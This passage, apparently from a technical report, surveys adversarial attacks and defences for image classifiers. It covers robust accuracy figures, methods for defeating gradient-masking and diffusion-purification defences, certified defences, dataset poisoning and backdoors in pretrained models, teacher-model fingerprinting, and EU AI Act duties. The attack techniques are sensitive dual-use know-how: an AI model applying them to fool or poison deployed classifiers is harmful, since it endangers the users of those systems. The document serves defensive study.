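The extra computation comes from step 2. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so three-step PGD makes the total about four times as large, and seven-step PGD about eight times. Three models from papers on faster adversarial training have robust accuracies of 43% to 45% on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, close to the 44.04% of the network that Mądry and colleagues released.

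### How robust the best models are

The leaderboard uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. In April 2026 it listed 98 defended models and one undefended model:

| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Most robust model, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

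The most robust model is a very large network trained with 300 million extra computer-generated pictures, 6,000 times as many as in CIFAR-10's training set. Even so, attacks that make changes people can hardly see cause it to misclassify about a fifth of the test pictures it would otherwise get right.

ImageNet researchers generally use half that budget, 4 out of 255, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest accuracy under AutoAttack among RobustBench's 30 ImageNet models is 62.12%, from a model that classifies 78.80% of unaltered pictures correctly. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack, presumably at the same budget. Its model has a billion weights and was trained on a billion pictures, a scale few companies could afford.

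These figures apply to one kind of perturbation. Training against ℓ∞ perturbations gives some protection against other kinds. The billion-weight model improved on earlier ℓ∞-trained models by about 14 points under ℓ2 attacks and 13 under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of the changes. But an attacker can choose whichever kind works best. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the worst attack for each model, accuracy was lower than random guessing. Adversarial patches are also far outside the usual budgets, because they can change pixels by any amount.

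### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel looked up that figure for 186 models on RobustBench. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the robust models lost on average, compared with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture and with the best ordinary model of any kind.

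| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Average accuracy on unaltered pictures | Loss against a similar architecture | Loss against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The comparison with a similar architecture better measures the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary models also differ in size and training data. It is still approximate. About half the matches are to a related architecture rather than the same one, but leaving these out noticeably changes the average loss only for CIFAR-100, where it falls to 14.0 points. For ImageNet, Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from an older training recipe even where a better one existed, so the true loss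 may be somewhat higher.

Newer robust models lose less accuracy. The average ImageNet accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model is only about one point less accurate than RobustBench's undefended network, although it is much larger and was trained on far more pictures. Another entry, MixedNUTS, combines a robust network with an ordinary one and reaches 95.19% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 69.71% under attack. The loss of accuracy therefore depends a good deal on how much data and computation the developer has, and a public model adapted by a small company may lose more than these leading models do.

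### Whether robust models categorise as people do

With an ideal defence, a classifier would change its answer only when a person would. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested how close four robust ImageNet classifiers come to this. The classifiers' robust accuracies ranged from 42.2% to 62.3% at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

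The researchers used an image generator to make pictures that two of the classifiers labeled differently. A search program adjusted the generator's inputs until one classifier was confident the picture showed, say, a lion and the other was confident it showed a race car. They made 1,008 such pictures, covering every pair of classifiers and eight classes. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

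People mostly agreed with one another. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, while each classifier's answer matched it only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. Each picture was one on which two classifiers gave opposite answers, so a person had to agree with exactly one of them, and the average over the four classifiers had to be about 50%. But none of the four agreed with people much more often than the others did. A classifier that matched human perception would have scored about 86%, and the others would have scored less.

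A second test avoids this problem. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust classifiers on the same pictures, none of which had been used to make them. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

The study included no ordinarily trained classifiers, so it doesn't show that adversarial training fails to bring models closer to human judgement. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work with simpler pictures in which people tended to agree with a robust model rather than an ordinary one. The study does show how little adversarial training controls outside its perturbation budget. The generated pictures were not small alterations of real photographs, and adversarial training doesn't directly teach a network how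 to classify such pictures. An attacker who can put any object in front of a camera isn't limited to small alterations either.

### Defences that hid their gradients

Adversarial training removes many of the perturbations that would fool a network. Many other defences have only made them harder to find. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classification. Raising a value from 100 to 101 changes nothing, because both round to 96, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the perturbations still exist. Raising a value by 5, from 108 to 113, raises the rounded value by 32, from 96 to 128.

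An attacker can get around this by running the picture through the real defence but computing the gradient as if the defence had left the picture unchanged. This method is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that it works well against blurring and JPEG compression because they change a picture so little that this assumption is nearly true. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs, as EOT does for changes of view.

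Defensive distillation had failed for a similar reason when Carlini and Wagner attacked the raw scores instead of the vanishing probabilities. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that the problem was widespread. According to Talluri, they broke seven defences from a single conference. The designers had usually tested their defences with standard attacks that relied on the gradients the defence had spoiled. A proper test needs an adaptive attack, one built by someone who knows how the defence works. By 2020 many designers were attempting such tests, but Tramèr and colleagues found that many of their defences still failed.

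RobustBench's table still contains some of the casualties. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 have robust accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35%, little better than no defence at all. More recent failures are subtler. Three of the leaderboard's higher entries added a component to a model that had already gone through adversarial training, and each seemed to improve it under AutoAttack. Stronger attacks reversed the result every time:

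| Component added | Original model | With the component, under AutoAttack | With the component, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top 2024 model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, on a 2021 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal values, which also removes some of the gradient. PGD with BPDA restored enough of the gradient to undo the gain in robustness. The successful attack on the third model combined AutoAttack with perturbations computed on the original network, which evidently still transferred. The added components gave no lasting protection, though they may not have made the models worse, since the modified models received closer scrutiny than the originals.

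The leading ImageNet model on RobustBench also uses MeanSparse, and Bunzel's 62.12% is its AutoAttack figure. It could fall in the same way.

### Cleaning the picture with a diffusion model

A purifier tries to remove the perturbation before the picture reaches the classifier. The best-known kind uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise a little at a time. The purifier adds random noise to the incoming picture to mask the perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to clean the picture. This approach is attractive because developers can add a purifier to an existing classifier without retraining it.

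DiffPure, the best known of these purifiers, was initially reported to have a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that two later groups put it at 46.84% and 45.83%, roughly level with Mądry's much older network. One group used PGD with the full gradient, averaged over the random noise. That gradient takes a lot of computation because it has to pass back through every cleaning step.

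*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) argues that earlier tests overstated how well purification works because they used inaccurate gradients and purified each attacked picture only once. Purification is random, so the same picture can fail on one attempt and succeed on another. Suppose a perturbed picture gets past the purifier 20% of the time. A single test will usually count it as a success for the defence, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of getting through at least once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism. Blocking repeated submissions would reduce this risk, but a camera that photographs a printed object many times a second resubmits it automatically.

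Kassis and colleagues also challenge the assumption behind purification, that the diffusion model pulls a perturbed picture back towards natural ones. They prove that a gradient attack through the whole system effectively targets the diffusion model, so that the purifier produces pictures the classifier gets wrong. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that purifiers seldom restore the classifier's original response and more often weaken or redirect the perturbation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers against an attacker who knew the random choices in advance, and similarly concluded that the purifiers resisted attacks mainly by being unpredictable.

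The worst result so far comes from an attack by Kassis and colleagues. It makes broad, smooth changes, which a denoiser is less likely to remove than fine grain. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard diffusion purifiers scored 0.0% on CIFAR-10 against it. The attack has no ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget, so this figure isn't comparable with the 46%. *TARO* also proposes a new purifier that did much better in the same test. Given the history of this kind of defence, that result needs confirmation from attackers who did not help to design the purifier.

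### A guarantee from random noise

In randomised smoothing, which Talluri credits to Cohen and colleagues, the defender makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the most common answer leads the others by a wide enough margin, the method guarantees that no small perturbation can change it.

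Suppose the classifier labels at least a share p of all possible noisy copies of picture x as "dog", with p above one half. An attacker adds a perturbation δ with ℓ2 norm r to x. The defender wants to know how far the share of "dog" labels could fall, without assuming anything else about the classifier.

Let u be the direction of δ, and consider a noisy picture z. Its position along that direction is s = u·(z − x). Moving the centre of the noise from x to x + δ multiplies the probability density at z by

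exp((r·s − r²/2) / σ²)

This factor depends only on s and grows with it, so the attack makes pictures far along the attacker's direction more common and those on the opposite side rarer. The worst possible classifier for the defender therefore answers "dog" when s is below some cut-off and gives another answer above it, because the attack makes the pictures with the lowest s the rarest.

Before the attack, s follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. For the share of "dog" answers to equal p, the cut-off has to be at σΦ⁻¹(p). After the attack, the mean of s is r, so the share of "dog" answers falls to

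Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

"Dog" keeps its majority as long as this is more than one half, which means that the expression in the brackets has to be positive. That holds for every r smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

No perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below R can change the smoothed answer, regardless of the attacker's knowledge or computing power. The proof works for any classifier because it uses only p.

With σ = 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is about 0.64. An attacker who spread a perturbation of that size evenly over 150,528 values could change each by about 0.0017, or 0.4 of one grey level on the 0 to 255 scale. The usual ImageNet limit of 4 levels per value allows an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1, more than nine times the certified radius. Even turning one black pixel white exceeds the radius, with a norm of 1.73. Changes larger than R may or may not fool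 the classifier, because the proof doesn't cover them.

A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise, which lowers p. Noise with σ = 0.5 is severe, since its typical size is half the range from black to white. Developers usually train the classifier on noisy pictures so that it recognises them more accurately.

The defender can't classify every possible noisy copy, so it classifies a sample and uses a statistical lower bound for p. If all of 1,000 copies come out as "dog", the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 when σ is 0.5. If all of 100,000 copies do, the radius is 1.91. A hundred times as much computation increases the radius by only about half, and it takes too long for a product that has to answer in a fraction of a second. Because the defender relies on a sample, there is also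 a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

### Finding and masking patches

Patches need their own defences. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) bases its defence on a patch's generality. A patch that works in any scene should also work when the defender pastes it into a different picture.

SentiNet uses the network's gradients to find the regions of a picture that most influenced the network's answer. It pastes each region onto a set of clean test pictures and counts how many then receive the same answer as the original. Covering part of a picture can itself cause mistakes, so SentiNet repeats the test with the region filled with noise. An adversarial patch changes many answers, while noise in its place changes few. SentiNet measures the normal range of results using clean pictures and flags anything outside it.

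SentiNet detected an average of 96.22% of attacks across patches, backdoor triggers and altered networks, and it passed 95.36% of clean pictures. Because it can detect triggers, it is useful to a developer who can't be sure that a downloaded model is clean. But the false alarms would be a problem in most products. If 100 of a million pictures contained a patch, SentiNet would catch about 96 of them and raise more than 46,000 false alarms.

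SentiNet offers no guarantees, although Chou and colleagues tried to defeat it themselves and report that a patch weak enough to escape detection no longer worked on most pictures. That argument applies only to reusable patches. SentiNet was not designed to catch a patch computed for one particular picture, or a faint perturbation spread over the whole picture. Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023), in *Jujutsu*, also criticise it for false alarms and for failing to locate patches reliably, though they were promoting a rival defence.

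Knowing where the patch is may not be enough to recover the right label. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a patch made a network label a drumstick "toaster". Covering the patch changed the label to "monitor", which was still wrong, because the cover also hid part of the drumstick. Their defence fills the covered area with a generated guess at what was there.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, offer a proof instead, and their method doesn't need to know where the patch is. The defender chooses a set of square masks such that at least one of them completely covers the patch, wherever it is. The program then works as follows:

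1. Classify the picture once with each mask in place. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each minority answer in turn. Keep the mask that produced it and add every mask in the set as a second mask. If all these answers match the minority answer, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

If the classifier would label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, no patch can make the program return a wrong answer. In step 1, the classifier gives the right answer when the mask covers the patch, so a wrong answer can't be unanimous. In step 2, a wrong minority answer always fails, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the right answer. If the right answer is in the minority, then with the first mask covering the patch, the classifier gives that answer under every second mask, so it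 passes and the program never reaches step 3.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean pictures correctly, compared with about 55% for earlier certified defences. 62.1% of pictures met the condition for the proof against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. This is a lower limit on accuracy under such an attack, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, whereas robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack is only an upper limit. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still describes PatchCleanser as the best certified patch defence for classifiers that give one label. However, the guarantee applies to a share of labelled test pictures, and the defender can't check the condition for a new picture without knowing its correct label.

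The proof also depends on the size of the patch. In a 224 × 224 picture, a 2% patch is about 32 pixels wide. With six mask positions along each side, the masks have to be 64 pixels wide, and the program has to classify each picture at least 36 times, or more than a thousand times in the worst case. Two such masks hide at most 16% of the picture. The largest flowers that Doan and colleagues used covered 20%, and a patch of that size would need masks about 121 pixels wide. Two of those can hide more than half of the picture, and few classifiers would label it correctly under every pair of masks. Xiang and colleagues can extend the method to several patches or other shapes, but the proof doesn't apply to a faint perturbation over the whole picture, because part of it always lies outside the masks.

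## Securing shared datasets and the models built on them

Adversarial training and similar defences change the classifier. A developer who uses public images and pretrained models can also check them before building on them. Most of these checks can confirm that a file is the one its publisher released, but few can show that the released file was clean.

### Records of origin

A dataset's provenance record states where each picture came from, when it was collected, who labelled it and how it was later changed. The record for a finished product should also name the dataset versions and the exact pretrained weights used to build it. If someone finds a fault in one release of ResNet-50, the developer of a shop's app needs this record to know whether the app is affected.

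The record doesn't prevent tampering, and it can be accurate even when the picture it describes is poisoned. It also tends not to cover the data used to train a pretrained model. Lohn points out that publishers don't always release a model's training data, and that a dishonest publisher could release a clean dataset instead of the poisoned one used for training.

### Fixed copies and checksums

A checksum is a short number that a program computes from every byte of a file. With a cryptographic checksum, or hash, changing one pixel of a picture gives a completely different number, and the hash is designed to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same number. If a dataset's publisher records a cryptographic checksum for each picture, anyone who downloads the picture later can detect a substitution. This blocks attackers who buy expired domains and change the pictures behind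 the links.

Checking downloaded images against published checksums works only if the publisher computed the checksums while the images were still clean. If an attacker controls a link before then, the checksum will match the poisoned image. COYO-700M had this problem because some of its domains had already expired on the day it came out.

Exact checksums also reject harmless copies. Websites often shrink or recompress old photographs to save space, which changes the file's bytes and therefore its checksum, even though the image looks the same to a person. By August 2022, a strict check would have discarded about 45% of LAION-400M, although Carlini and colleagues found nothing malicious in the changes they examined.

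A perceptual hash gives similar values to pictures that look alike, so a check based on one accepts resized copies. The check would still detect a cat picture replaced with a truck, but it would probably accept the poisoned dog images made by Shafahi and colleagues, which could be almost identical to the originals.

A publisher can avoid changing links by distributing the pictures as one fixed copy, with a checksum for the whole collection. The publisher then takes on the storage costs and any legal trouble over the photographs. A fixed copy also keeps pictures that should be removed, like the illegal images found in LAION-5B, until someone issues a new version and users switch to it.

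### Signed model files

An attacker who can replace a model file on a website may also be able to replace the checksum posted beside it. A digital signature protects against this because the attacker can't sign an altered file without the publisher's secret key. The publisher uses that key and the file's checksum to produce the signature, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key.

A valid signature shows who published a model but not how they trained it. A publisher who planted a latent backdoor in a teacher model could still sign it. Signatures also don't help when the attacker is already inside the organisation. Lohn describes how attackers got into Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, and made changes to its code that went unnoticed for several years. If Juniper had signed the altered code, the signature would have been valid.

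Users also have to check that the signer is the one they expected. In typosquatting, an attacker publishes malicious software under a name easily confused with that of a popular package. Lohn reports at least 40 cases on PyPI between 2017 and 2020, and one of these attackers got more than half a million downloads. The same trick could work with a model file that carries the attacker's own genuine signature.

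### Screening for poisoned pictures

The simplest screening program compares each label with a model's own prediction, as Northcutt and colleagues did to find label errors. This could catch a stop sign labelled "speed limit", but a model trained on the poisoned dataset may have learned the attacker's trigger and predict the false label too. The developer therefore needs some trusted pictures to train the screening model, and a small company may not have enough.

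Poisoned images with correct labels need a different test. In the earlier number-line example, the poisoned dog landed among the fish, so a program could flag it because its nearest neighbours have a different label. This works only if the screening network places the picture where the attacker intended, and the program will also flag some unpoisoned dog pictures that look unusual.

Huang and colleagues measured how densely other images cluster around each captioned web image in a CLIP model's embedding space. The surroundings of images with a backdoor trigger were much sparser than those of clean images. Their program could screen CC3M in 15 minutes on four GPUs, and they found the repeated birthday cakes with it.

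Even an imperfect filter can be useful. Suppose it removes 95% of poisoned pictures and 1% of clean ones. If an attacker puts 300 poisoned pictures in a dataset of 3 million, the filter leaves 15 of them and discards about 30,000 clean ones. Fifteen would probably be too few for a backdoor, since Carlini and Terzis found that even 75 had a weaker effect in datasets of more than a million. Their attack on a single chosen picture is harder to screen for, because it can work with three copies and needs no visible trigger.

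### Testing a model before reusing it

A developer who downloads a pretrained model can start by measuring its accuracy on each class separately. This might have exposed the *BadNets* detector with the bomb trigger.

The developer can also search, for each class, for the smallest patch that pushes almost any picture into that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, the model may have a backdoor. This test fails if the backdoor's target class isn't in the model yet, as with the latent backdoors of Yao and colleagues. It also misses tampering that affects only one chosen picture.

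A teacher model that passes all these tests can still leave its students with ordinary weaknesses, because an attacker can compute perturbations on any public model. Dealing with these weaknesses requires knowing which products share a teacher, or making the student differ from its teacher.

### Tracing a product to its teacher

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, found a way to identify a student's teacher from its top label alone. The earlier method of Wang and colleagues needed all the scores. The new one works as follows:

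1. Take an ordinary photograph and a candidate teacher.
2. Start from a plain grey picture and adjust it until the teacher's copied layers give nearly the same values for it as for the photograph.
3. Send both pictures to the product and note whether they receive the same label.
4. Repeat with other photographs and other candidates, and choose the candidate with the most matches.

The adjusted picture may look like coloured noise, so most networks label it differently from the photograph. A student model that copied the candidate's layers usually gives both images the same label.

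Chen and colleagues correctly identified the teachers of all 126 students they tested, using 100 pairs of pictures for each of seven candidate teachers. The candidates included two versions of AlexNet, an older image network, from different publishers. Fifty pairs per candidate, or 700 queries in total, were enough.

These students had kept the copied layers frozen. Accuracy generally fell as Chen and colleagues fine-tuned more layers, and it was 65.9% when the students left out the last two blocks of the teacher's layers. The method also wrongly named a candidate for 5 of 18 students whose teacher wasn't on the list, and for 5 of 36 models that had no teacher. A match is therefore a good lead for an investigator but weak proof by itself.

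Querying a product can help identify its teacher, the public model it was built on. If someone discovers a backdoor in a public model, such queries could help find the products built on it, even when their makers kept no records. An attacker could use the same queries to identify a product's teacher and then compute perturbations that match the teacher's internal layers, so a company gains little protection from keeping its teacher's name secret.

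### Retraining without the teacher's weights

Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, tried to keep the benefits of a teacher without copying its weights. The student starts from random weights and learns the new task. During training, a penalty also encourages its internal values on each picture to resemble the teacher's:

Σₗ ‖fₗ(x, θ) − fₗ(x, θ₀)‖²

Here fₗ is the output of layer l, and θ and θ₀ are the student's and teacher's weights. The penalty covers only the shop's own photographs, so the two networks can behave quite differently on other pictures, including perturbed ones.

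Two further steps keep the student from copying the teacher too closely. Dropout switches off a random 10% of the feature maps during training, so the student can't match every detail. Weight averaging combines the weights from many points late in training.

Chin and colleagues tested this against an attack by Rezaei and Liu, which needs only the public teacher. The attack alters a picture so that one value in the teacher's last hidden layer becomes very large and the others stay near zero. The table gives averages over five tasks (dogs, birds, human actions, indoor scenes and flowers), with an ImageNet ResNet-18 as the teacher. An attack counted as successful if it changed a correct answer to any wrong one. DELTA starts from the teacher's weights and fine-tunes them with the same penalty.

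| Training method | Accuracy on clean pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| New last layer only | 77.2% | 92.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of all layers | 81.6% | 56.5% |
| DELTA | 83.0% | 74.3% |
| DELTA with adversarial training | 81.7% | 54.7% |
| Random starting weights with the penalty | 81.7% | 31.8% |
| Renofeation | 81.7% | 6.9% |
| Random starting weights, no teacher | 67.9% | 5.5% |

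Starting from random weights more than halved the attack success rate seen with DELTA, and dropout and averaging removed most of the rest. Renofeation's accuracy was 6.3 percentage points below DELTA's on dogs but less than 2 points below on any other task, and it was slightly higher on birds and actions. Chin and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell most on dogs because the dog pictures all come from ImageNet, which made the original weights especially useful there. Training also takes longer, since they ran 90,000 steps from random weights and then more for the averaging, compared with 30,000 for fine-tuning.

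The results also help explain why full fine-tuning protects some students but not others. The attack fooled the fine-tuned flower model 14.1% of the time and the fine-tuned dog model 89.4% of the time. Across methods and tasks, the attack succeeded more often when the student had stayed closer to the teacher.

The attack was strong in that it could change each pixel value by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to be easily visible, but it was computed only on the teacher. The low success rates therefore don't show how well Renofeation would resist an attacker who queries the student or trains a surrogate for the same task.

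### Checking the student's answer with smaller models

In *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) left the student unchanged and added small checking models called differentiators, each of which tells only two classes apart. They built each differentiator from the teacher by removing the connections and filters that matter least for its two classes, which makes it behave differently from the teacher on perturbed pictures.

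Suppose the student identifies a face as Alice. The program picks five differentiators at random from those that compare Alice with somebody else. If any of them does not classify the face as Alice, the program rejects the picture. An attacker therefore has to fool the student and all five differentiators with one perturbation.

Wu and colleagues tested this defence against the attack by Wang and colleagues that matches a teacher's internal layers. They compared the defence with two that Wang's group had proposed. One deletes random pixels from the input, and the other retrains the student to move its internal values away from the teacher's.

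| Task and defence | Accuracy on clean pictures | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 83 people, no defence | 98.1% | 92.5% | 99.8% |
| Faces, random pixels deleted | 49.0% | 4.8% | 90.8% |
| Faces, internal values moved | 95.1% | 20.6% | 79.0% |
| Faces, differentiators | 91.6% | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| German road signs, no defence | 96.5% | 43.5% | 95.2% |
| Road signs, random pixels deleted | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.9% |
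| Road signs, internal values moved | 94.0% | 8.4% | 62.7% |
| Road signs, differentiators | 92.9% | 5.6% | 8.1% |

The differentiators were the only defence that stopped most untargeted attacks on both tasks. They lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on faces and 3.6 on road signs, largely because they sometimes reject a genuine picture. In a face recognition system, that would mean turning away about one more legitimate user in 15. They also increased the time per answer on a single processor core from 0.54 seconds to 2.11.

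Storage could be a bigger problem than Wu and colleagues suggest. With 83 people there are 3,403 pairs, and each pair needs its own differentiator. Their estimate of 3% extra memory seems to include only one list of removed connections, which takes up 14.25 megabytes. Storing a separate list for every pair would take about 48 gigabytes.

The defence also depends heavily on secrecy. When Wu and colleagues gave the attacker exact copies of the pruned models, untargeted success rose to 80.1% and targeted success to 26.2%. When the attacker knew the method but not how much of each layer had been removed, the rates were 40.0% and 10.1%. They conclude that the system remains robust when the attacker knows the defence, but a success rate of 80.1% hardly supports this for untargeted attacks.

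### Using private or more varied data

A company could instead train on its own pictures and share neither data nor weights. In Chin and colleagues' last row, training without a teacher lowered the attack's success rate to 5.5%, but accuracy was 15 points below DELTA's. When they kept only a third of the training pictures, the gap grew to 36 points. The loss of accuracy is therefore greatest for the small developers who depend most on public models.

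Keeping a dataset private gives limited protection. In Szegedy's experiment, perturbations transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. Someone at the company or one of its suppliers can also poison a private dataset, which outsiders can't inspect.

More varied data may reduce ordinary mistakes, and it seems to have made the models in Bommasani's study less likely to fail together. It protects much less against a planted trigger because, as Carlini and Terzis found, the trigger's strength depends more on the number of poisoned pictures than on their share of the dataset. Collecting from more websites also gives an attacker more places to insert poisoned pictures.

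### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to control their data and protect their models, but these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. Systems already on sale by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An app that recognises a shop's products would not normally count as high-risk.

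The current text of Article 10, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires suitable practices for recording where data comes from and for labelling and cleaning it. Datasets must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". The article doesn't mention deliberate poisoning. It also doesn't make clear how much a developer who downloads only a model trained on ImageNet must know about the dataset.

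Article 15 is more specific, requiring developers, where appropriate, to take measures against data poisoning, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. It sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

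The Act's use of "robustness" can mislead technical readers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine learning researchers use the word for resistance to both accidents and attacks. Article 15 instead puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity. This matters in practice because the 2026 amendment treats a system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies certain conditions in a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act.

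### Official guidance

Other official documents give advice without imposing duties. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, gives developers common names for the attacks and describes the limits of known defences. For web-scale datasets, it recommends that publishers release cryptographic hashes and that downloaders check them. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, FBI and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *AI Data Security* with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends tracking where data came from, verifying it with checksums and signing trusted revisions. These measures help against later tampering, but they would not catch a poisoned image that had a good provenance record and a valid signature.

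Lohn's report for CSET makes recommendations mainly to the US government. He wants defence and intelligence agencies to look for new attacks, list the most critical shared resources, and offer vetted copies from a trusted source. He also suggests public competitions to detect tampering, government teams that test systems by attacking them, grants for basic maintenance, and international talks on which resources should be off limits to attackers. Vetted copies would probably help small developers most, since each could rely on one careful inspection instead of doing its own. But if the inspectors missed a backdoor, every user of the vetted copy would inherit it.

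### When nobody maintains a dataset

Under the European Union's AI Act, responsibility falls mainly on the company that puts a high-risk system on the market. Its suppliers normally have to agree in writing to give it the information and help it needs to comply. Suppliers who release their work to the public under a free, open-source licence are exempt, unless what they release is a general-purpose AI model. Someone who offers ResNet-50 weights under such a licence would therefore usually have no duty to help. The rule doesn't mention datasets, so it is less clear whether their creators have this duty.

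For other products, these articles don't require anyone to maintain an abandoned dataset. In practice, its users have to do this themselves by keeping a fixed copy with its checksums and watching for reports of faults. A developer who has only a model's weights can't even do this for the images used to train the model.

Handing a dataset to a new maintainer is also risky. Lohn describes a volunteer who tired of maintaining Event-Stream, a software library with two million downloads a week, and handed it to another volunteer. The new maintainer promptly added code to steal Bitcoin from users of one digital wallet. A dataset's new maintainer could just as easily replace pictures and publish matching checksums.
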